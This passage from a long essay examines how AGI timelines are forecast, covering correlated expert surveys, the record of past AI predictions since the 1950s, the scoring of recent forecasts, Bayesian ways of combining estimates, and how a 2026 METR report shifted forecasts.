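independent ones. The 2023 question about HLMI had 1,714 respondents. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten independent opinions, and even with a correlation of 0.01 they are worth only about 95. The narrow confidence interval around the survey's average therefore shows how precisely AI Impacts measured researchers' opinions. It does not show how close those opinions are to the truth.

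AI researchers' forecasts are probably substantially correlated, because the researchers read the same papers, use the same systems and have watched the same successes. The 13-year shift in their forecasts between 2022 and 2023 would be almost impossible if thousands of people had formed their views separately. In autumn 2026, METR's report changed several prominent forecasts within weeks, so an error in the report would affect all of them.

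Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates stronger evidence because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. But researchers who answer surveys have read about the models, people who build the models read the surveys, and forecasters on Metaculus use both. The agreement should still count as evidence, since each group could have rejected the others' conclusions, but it should count for much less than agreement among three independent methods.

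The same doubt applies to the agreement within LEAP. In the summer of 2025, superforecasters' average expected level of impact was 0.36 below the experts', and by spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to 0.17. Superforecasters may have studied the new evidence for themselves and reached a similar conclusion. Or they may have moved towards the experts' forecasts because the experts knew more about AI, which would be sensible. In that case, the superforecasters' 80% adds little evidence beyond the experts' 80%.

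## How past predictions about AI have fared

Nobody will know for decades whether an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 was a good forecast. But researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Sceptics point out that people have been saying AI will arrive "soon" for seventy years, and conclude that anyone who says so now deserves less trust.

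Forecasters generally overestimated how fast AI would improve during the field's first fifteen years or so, but did so much less consistently over the next few decades. Since 2022, most have underestimated how fast it would improve.

### The promises of the 1950s and 1960s

Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In the same talk he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

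In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a prediction of AGI by 1980. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the early predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, found that the full passage is more cautious. Simon expected machines to be technically able to do any job, but not to be the cheapest way to do every job, and he thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Even on that reading he was wrong, because machines in 1980 were far from able to do every job.

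Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961, at the age of 33, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

A more extravagant quotation is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also described a robot that could explore the Moon alone for months, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor.

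Forecasters sometimes push back their dates, as the mathematician I. J. Good did. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date.

Other scientists were more doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Muehlhauser guesses that after less than 15 hours of reading and talking to optimists he might have believed them, but that after more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon. He acknowledges that this is easier to think in hindsight.

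The earliest known survey also suggests that the famous optimists were not typical. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. The largest group, 42%, correctly said it would take more than 50 years. About 27% said within 20 years, and 32% said in 20 to 50 years.

### The quiet decades

Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973. By 1973, researchers had found that programs that worked on simplified problems failed on realistic ones, and the British government was about to stop funding AI at all but two universities. After that, few experts said they expected human-level AI in the medium term.

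AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, mainly because of "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Researchers who remembered the 1960s warned their colleagues against exaggeration, and in 1984, during the boom, they introduced the term "AI winter" for what might follow.

One large collection of predictions contains only three individual dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three came from extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. So the claim that experts have always predicted human-level AI soon is wrong for about twenty years of the field's history.

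### Twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years or more, but many were for a date about two decades away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for a date 16 to 25 years away, as were 13 of the 33 (39%) from journalists, writers and other non-experts. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work look important, but too distant for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career.

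Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had not expected the experts to do well. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right, and no one has had that kind of feedback on a date for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone who gives a date should be much less certain of it.

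By 2012, fifteen of the predictions had failed. The number of years they had given until AI would arrive varied in much the same way as in the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains the flaw in this inference. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three rounds of ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two rounds of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions. Half of the failures would be ten-year predictions, although these were only a third of the total. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines, on average, than the rest. If they don't, the newer predictions must differ from the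 older ones.

AI Impacts then compared old and new predictions directly, after removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries, which left 65. Predictions from before and after 2000 were similar, so Armstrong and Sotala may have been right for the wrong reason. But all six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance one time in 64.

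The collection also over-represents optimists because, according to MIRI, the research institute that commissioned it, people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish a prediction. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the dates in public statements are roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. Forecasts from broad surveys therefore need less correction for this bias than dates people volunteered in interviews.

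Forecasters can keep putting AGI twenty years away without forecasting badly. If AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, it takes twenty years to reach a 50% chance, and after a decade without AGI the wait is still twenty years. The forecast becomes less believable only as the failures accumulate. Someone who had held this view since 1956 would have given a 9% chance to the next 70 years passing without AGI. Under Davidson's formula, the wait even grows with each failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the wait until a 50% chance was 299 years in 1956 and is 369 years now.

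Until AGI arrives, a prediction of its date can only fail or remain open, so the record could not have included any successes. The median predicted date in Armstrong and Sotala's version of the collection is 2030, so at least half of the predicted dates have not yet passed.

### Forecasts since 2022

Forecasters now make precise short-term predictions that can be scored. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers.

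One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than expected on three written tests. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

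All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the four mistakes are not independent. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and climate experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

A survey for 2025 attracted people who followed AI closely. Half of its 421 forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

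| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 81% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
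| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most of the tests but were much further off on the last two questions. Revenue was almost twice what they expected, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI, and the share of Americans naming technology was less than a third of what they expected.

LEAP's more varied panel was further off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that LEAP's experts expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was already 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on hard programming contests, Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI scored 53% a year before that date.

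The panel also underestimated revenue. Its superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

AI nearly reached the level of one end-of-year forecast before the survey had closed. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours (3 hours and 24 minutes). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

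Todd is a member of the panel and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had some interest in finding that others had underestimated the pace of progress. But he also reports his own misses, and the figures are easy to check. He says he made his early errors because AI progress had recently sped up and he wrongly guessed that it would slow halfway back to the older trend.

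### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 the median researcher responding to ESPAI expected AI to solve an open problem of the same class as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems for which a foundation offers a million dollars each, in about 2054. OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed on 20 November (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

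Events should arrive before a forecaster's median date about half the time, so a single early arrival doesn't prove that the forecaster was badly wrong. The probability forecasters gave to such an early date matters more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 LEAP's experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is less than a 10% chance by the end of 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that the middle half of the experts ranged from 30% to 81%, so even the more optimistic ones probably expected a longer wait. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027.

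The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November surprised people who had watched AI solve other famous problems for months. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that it came as a huge surprise even though OpenAI had announced solutions to 722 open problems on 6 October. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

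In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used this same problem to explain why predicted dates for AI are unreliable. Project managers can often estimate how long a known amount of work will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will have the insight that solves a major problem. The events of 2026 support that distinction and show that an unpredictable insight can come decades early as well as decades late.

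The ESPAI answers also seem inconsistent. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, and "every task" includes solving famous mathematical problems. A year later, their date for solving such a problem was 2054. This further suggests that many respondents have no settled date in mind, and it is a reason not to move their HLMI date forward by the same 28 years.

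### Forecasts that were too fast

Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly been too optimistic. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, marks one of its five settled forecasts as correct and four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing claims, so its sample is less accurate than the average forecast. Todd thinks the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to eighteen.

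Some of these claims are too vague to score. The Ledger also counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as a miss. Programmers did start delegating substantial work to agents that year, so whether he was wrong depends on what "join the workforce" means. Anthropic's forecast of AI with the abilities of a Nobel laureate by late 2026 or early 2027 is similarly unclear. A commenter on jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* reads it as a claim about work that a laureate could do in hours or days, not about discoveries that take years.

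*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is much easier to grade. It is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about two and a half years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the scenario's numerical measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress predicted to take a year would take about a year and a half. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%.

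AI 2027 predicted that AI would fix 85% of the faults in a standard software test by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's market value would reach $500 billion four months before it did, and overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

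Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario they were grading, though they published the full list of predictions and results. The predicted date for the scenario's central event, a rapid takeoff to superintelligence, has not arrived yet. If progress held steady at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect it somewhat later because growth in computing power will probably slow.

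AI researchers' older forecasts for particular tasks have erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares dates from the 2016 ESPAI survey with what happened, and finds six too early and six too late. Researchers expected AI to write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list, by 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but none had when the magazine checked.

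Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now, and they were right.

### How much a wrong prediction should count

A simple model shows how far past failures should lower trust in the next prediction. Suppose someone predicts AGI within 20 years, and we don't know whether people who make such predictions have any skill. If they do, their predictions come true half the time. If they don't, their predictions come true at the base rate, about 5% by Davidson's formula with the central first-trial probability. We initially treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

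Before any failures, the chance that the prediction comes true is the average of 50% and 5%, or 27.5%. After *k* independent failures, the probability of skill is

0.5^*k* / (0.5^*k* + 0.95^*k*).

| Independent failures | Probability of skill | Chance that the next prediction comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 34% | 21% |
| 2 | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% |
| 15 | below 0.01% | 5% |

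The last column never falls below 5% because a forecaster with a hopeless record gives us no information, which leaves us with the probability we would have had without the forecast. Seventy years of bad predictions are therefore a reason to distrust the people who made them, but not to think AGI is less likely than the base rate, which already counts the years of failure.

Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, but they were far from independent, because many came from a small group who knew one another and shared the same ideas. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they count as about two independent failures under the formula used earlier for survey respondents. The chance that the next prediction comes true is then 15%, instead of the 5% it would be if all fifteen failures were independent.

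The model also assumes that today's forecasters resemble the old ones. Simon and Minsky were judging programs that solved toy problems, whereas forecasters can now measure how AI performs on paid work. If there is an even chance that this difference makes the old record irrelevant, the result is the average of 15% and 27.5%, or about 21%, so the old failures justify discounting today's forecasts but not dismissing them.

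### From test scores to the rest of the century

Recent forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve, so it is reasonable to adjust forecasts of test scores over the next year or two toward faster progress. It is much less clear that forecasts of a transformation of society by 2100 should be adjusted in the same way.

People's accuracy on short-term questions has so far had little relation to their long-term views. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on how fast AI's test scores will rise but disagree about whether AI that passes every test will soon do most jobs, because one of them thinks the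 tests leave out most of what makes jobs hard.

There is hardly any direct evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for exercises that had predicted events at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, and the data needed to judge others could be hard to find.

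Since both kinds of error are common, forecasters should probably spread their probability over a wider range of dates. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of AGI within 24 years of the end of 2026, and an 80% chance that it takes between 12 and 48 years. That range allows for an error of a factor of two in either direction. If past mistakes suggest a factor of four instead, the range becomes 6 to 96 years.

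On a bell curve with a logarithmic scale, the median stays at 2050, but the probability of AGI by 2100 falls from 98% to 85%, and the probability of AGI within six years rises from under 1% to 10%.

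## Combining the arguments into one probability

The general arguments give very different probabilities for this century. An estimate based on years of effort gives a 17% chance of AGI by 2100, one based on doublings of output gives a 26% chance of another jump in growth, and surveyed experts say 80%. These estimates are for slightly different events, and several rely on the same facts. A forecaster who wants a single probability can average them, or start from one and adjust it for the others.

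### Averages

To take a weighted average, the forecaster multiplies each estimate by its weight, which is the share of trust it deserves, and adds the results. With equal weights, 17% and 80% give about 49%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 48%.

As with the survey answers, the two ways of averaging differ when one estimate is extreme. If the higher estimate is still 80% but the lower is 0.1% instead of 17%, the ordinary average is 40% and the average based on odds is 6%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the two estimates is right but doesn't know which. If the true figure is equally likely to be 80% or 0.1%, the overall chance is 40%. Averaging the odds makes more sense if both numbers come from well-informed people with good judgement. Someone who says 0.1% is claiming to know much more than someone who says 5%, but the ordinary average barely changes between the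 two.

Both kinds of average always fall between the estimates that go into them. Averaging is therefore a mistake if the estimates rest on separate evidence, because separate pieces of evidence pointing the same way should move the probability further than any one of them would alone.

### Updating a prior

The alternative is to start from a prior and update it with the Bayes factor of the new evidence. The calculation uses odds:

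new odds = old odds × Bayes factor.

A probability of 17% means odds of 17 to 83, or 0.205. (For simplicity, this treats AGI as always transformative.) Suppose someone finds evidence that is ten times more likely if transformative AI is coming by 2100 than if it isn't. The odds rise to 2.05, and the probability to 2.05/3.05, or 67%. The table repeats this calculation for weaker and stronger evidence, and for the lower and higher priors that come from first-trial probabilities of 1/1000 and 1/100.

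| Prior by 2100 | Evidence 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier | 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16% | 39% | 66% |
| 17% | 38% | 67% | 86% |
| 30% | 56% | 81% | 93% |

The prior matters a great deal when the evidence is weak. If the evidence multiplies the odds of transformative AI by 3, someone who starts at 6% ends up below 50%, while someone who starts at 30% ends up above it. If it multiplies the odds by 30, both end up above 50%.

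Choosing the factor is the hard part. Suppose there is a 60% chance that experts would give a probability as high as 80% if transformative AI is coming by 2100, and a 20% chance that they would do so if it isn't, perhaps because recent progress has made them too optimistic. The factor is then 3, and the prior rises from 17% to 38%. Accepting the experts' 80% means using a factor of about 20. A sceptic who thinks experts would be equally confident either way should use a factor of 1 and stay at 17%.

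### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two analysts both start from a probability of 17%, and each finds evidence with a Bayes factor of 5, which raises their estimate to 51%. If they read the same report, their combined estimate should still be 51%. If they studied entirely separate evidence, the factors multiply to 25 and the combined estimate is 84%. To combine two forecasts, we therefore need to know how much of their evidence is shared.

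The same problem arises with surveys. Experts might start from 17%, double the odds because economic growth has accelerated over ten thousand years, and multiply them by ten because of what they know about AI. Together these steps multiply the odds by 20, which gives 80%. A forecaster who accepts their answer and then doubles the odds again because of the history of growth arrives at 89%, with the extra nine points coming from counting the growth argument twice.

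Nobody knows how many of the surveyed experts have considered the growth argument, and many AI researchers probably haven't. But economists and superforecasters on a panel about AI are likely to have come across it, and all of the experts know that seventy years of research have not produced AGI. To limit double counting of these arguments, a forecaster can start with the best-informed estimate and adjust it only for what the people who made it left out.

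### Karnofsky's 2021 estimate

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky combined most of the general arguments with more technical ones and put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. The table shows these figures beside the probabilities he drew on.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of effort, researchers and computing power (Davidson) | 8% | 13% | 20% |
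| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cost of training an AI model as big as a human brain (Cotra) | over 10% | 50% by 2055 | 80% |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | over 10% | 50% | 67% |

His overall figures are close to the two middle rows. He classes the survey and Cotra's forecast as probability estimates, and the other arguments as "angles on the burden of proof". Those include Davidson's prior, the history of economic growth, the claim that this century is unlikely to be the most important, and the record of past predictions. So of the arguments that need no knowledge of how AI works, only the survey directly supports his 67%, and its respondents did have that knowledge.

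If we treat Davidson's 20% for 2100 as the prior, Karnofsky's 67% implies that everything else he considered had a Bayes factor of 8. The implied factor is about 7 for 2060, but little more than 1 for 2036, because Davidson's 8% was already close to Karnofsky's estimate. The technical evidence available in 2021 therefore greatly raised Karnofsky's probability of transformative AI by 2060 and by 2100, but hardly changed his probability for 2036.

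The general arguments still matter to his conclusion. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a Bayes factor of 8 would have raised his probability to only 0.8%. He needed a prior of about 20% for a survey and a rough comparison with the brain to support his conclusion.

Karnofsky did not want to rely only on AI researchers. He compares doing so to asking companies that develop solar panels or extract oil to forecast climate change. They have some relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a different skill from building the technology. He also saw signs that the researchers had not thought very hard about their answers. Outside specialists reviewed several of the reports he used, though not Roodman's study of growth or Muehlhauser's study of past predictions.

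Karnofsky agrees with critics that the group of people discussing these questions was small, similar in outlook and insular. Some critics want to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have reached a consensus, as they have on climate change. He replies that there may not be time, and that someone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to notice anything important. These are good reasons to prepare before the experts agree, but they don't make his 67% estimate more accurate. If the people who produced his sources shared an error, averaging their results would not have removed it.

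### Whether AI has a reference class

Some critics think the general arguments should not count as base rates. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) told Hanson that no past situation is similar enough to AI to give an outside view of when it will arrive. He also suspected that people choose their analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be.

Yudkowsky developed the complaint in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, starting from experiments in which base rates clearly work. In one, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they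 said they had usually finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too. They would have forecast better by ignoring their plans and relying on that record.

These forecasts work because one essay is much like another. Yudkowsky compares the method to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many earlier draws. With AI, people disagree about which earlier cases to use. One participant put AI that improves itself in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson put it with the start of farming and industry, and predicted another great acceleration in growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which nothing went on as before. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one. Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument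 "reference class tennis".

Yudkowsky's essay suggests testing whether the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble one another. The mathematical conjectures fail this test, since two conjectures have far more in common with each other than either has with AGI. The agricultural and industrial revolutions do better, because they differed so much from each other that a revolution caused by AI might not look out of place. But two cases provide little evidence about the wider class they belong to.

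Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with a base rate, and had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people. He regards outside and inside views as ends of a scale. Outside views use simple, visible features that have proved useful before, while inside views use more abstract ideas and longer chains of inference, which leave more room for mistakes. He thought "intelligence" and "self-improvement" were abstractions whose value still needed checking.

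Kokotajlo (2021) objects to the phrase "outside view" itself. *Taboo "Outside View"* lists things that people had called an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey, adding time because projects usually run late, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. People had called Cotra's forecast both an outside view and an inside view. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The experiments that support reference classes provide no evidence about the other methods, but the shared name makes those methods seem equally well supported.

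He also criticises forecasters who calculate an answer by several methods and then combine the results with weights chosen by intuition. He says Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, doesn't recommend this. Davidson's 20% depends on weights of this kind, as does any average of the numbers in this reference. Such averages can still be useful, but they are less precise than they look. It is better to show how the answer changes with the weights than to defend one set.

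A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post found the old distinction useful and the proposed ban too absolute. The reviewer points out that people also misuse the word "truth", which is no reason to give it up, and would instead ask people who say "outside view" what they mean. Another reader keeps both phrases because they distinguish looking for patterns from reasoning about causes, without implying that either is better.

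The best defence of base rates is that they check overconfidence. In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years. Davidson's formula, with its central inputs, would have given AGI a 6% chance of arriving in that time. Davidson chose those inputs sixty years later, but even a much higher prior would have given Simon reason to ask what made his field so different. The check can also fail, as a base rate drawn from the record of mathematical conjectures did for the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Yudkowsky is right that a base rate for AI should not end the argument, but that is a weak reason to leave it out.

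### Ten steps multiplied together

A forecaster can also break the arrival of AI into the steps it requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges gave probabilities from about 10% to 45%. They require transformative AGI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and to be in large-scale use by 2043. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

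| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
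| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The arithmetic is valid if every step is necessary and every probability takes the earlier steps into account. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%. People who are reluctant to assign 95% to anything uncertain will therefore get a low answer for any event they divide into enough steps.

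Forecasters can also easily forget how strongly the steps depend on one another. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Taken separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five chances gives about 3%. But the chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because they tend to succeed or fail together. After four successes, a forecaster should be almost sure that progress is fast and give the fifth step nearly 90%.

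Multiplying the probabilities of each step also gives a misleading result when success in one area makes another step unnecessary. Very efficient algorithms would reduce the cost of running AGI and the number of chips it needs. AI that was poor at physical work but excellent at research could design robots to do that work. A list of requirements leaves out such routes unless its steps are defined broadly enough to include them.

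Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered both errors and believe they avoided them. They say their steps don't assume any particular kind of algorithm. They also adjusted the later probabilities for a world on its way to AGI, in which companies build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, while regulation and war become more likely. Without that adjustment, their 46% for chips and power would have been substantially lower. These points fairly answer anyone who rejects the result merely because it is a product of ten numbers.

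The result still depends heavily on the 16% probability for running costs. That number comes partly from an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu used. With the lower figure, AGI would probably be cheap to run and would need fewer chips. Raising the probabilities for running costs and chips to 90%, with the others unchanged, increases the result from 0.4% to 4.4%.

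Doubts about the method matter even more. Someone might give 80% weight to the 0.4% estimate and 20% to the roughly 25% chance of AGI by 2043 implied by the LEAP experts' answers. The weighted average is about 5%, more than ten times the original estimate. Part of the gap between the two forecasts comes from LEAP's definition of AGI, which is easier to meet.

The estimate is weak evidence about the chance by 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AI to make stunning advances by 2043 and think transformative AGI is substantially more likely after that. Davidson's formula with its central inputs gives only about a 4% chance of AGI between the start of 2027 and 2043. So a person could agree that AGI is very unlikely by 2043 and still accept a prior of 17% for the century.

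### War, disaster and a deliberate halt

The last five steps in the table are interruptions, with a 38% chance of avoiding all of them. Many other forecasts, including the survey answers about HLMI and the dates from Lifland and colleagues, are conditional on research continuing. To make them unconditional, we have to estimate the chance of an interruption and what would happen after one.

Suppose the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is 67% if research continues. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a serious interruption, and that transformative AI would then have a 30% chance of arriving by 2100 anyway. The unconditional probability is

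0.7 × 67% + 0.3 × 30% = 56%.

If the interruption were certain to last past 2100, the result would be 47%.

The length of an interruption matters as much as its probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a depression happens about once in 200 years, or roughly a 10% chance in twenty years. They also assume that half of such depressions would delay AGI beyond 2043, so they put the chance of a delay from this cause at 5%. A war over Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, might delay AGI by fifteen years. That could easily push AGI past 2043, but would make much less difference to the probability of AGI by 2100.

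Base rates need a smaller correction for interruptions, because the history they come from already includes some. AI research has been through funding collapses, recessions and a pandemic since 1956, and Davidson's 17% reflects the lack of success in all those years. Subtracting more for ordinary setbacks would count them twice. The correction should instead cover events such as a nuclear war or an international ban on AI development, which have not happened in that period.

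A deliberate halt also becomes more likely as AI gets more powerful. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Evidence of rapid progress can therefore raise the conditional probability much more than the unconditional one. Suppose such evidence raises the conditional probability from 67% to 86%, but also raises the chance of a halt lasting past 2100 from 10% to 20%. The unconditional probability then rises only from 60% to 69%.

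### What one report did to forecasts in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The report still changed many forecasts. Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), describes a strong update towards AI soon automating AI research, although his own prior deliberately ignores what AI can do. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), considers the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier.

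Sceptics have given good reasons to use a smaller Bayes factor for METR's report, but not to ignore it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will master other kinds of work, and suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the speed-up as AI's help does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites company data showing that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than popular forecasts imply. If METR's findings are five times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't, a 17% prior rises to 51%. If they are only twice as likely, it rises to 29%. Much of the change in people's forecasts also moved probability from later decades to the next few years, which leaves the total for the century the same. Updating on METR's report, and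 then again on the forecasts that changed because of it, counts the same evidence twice.
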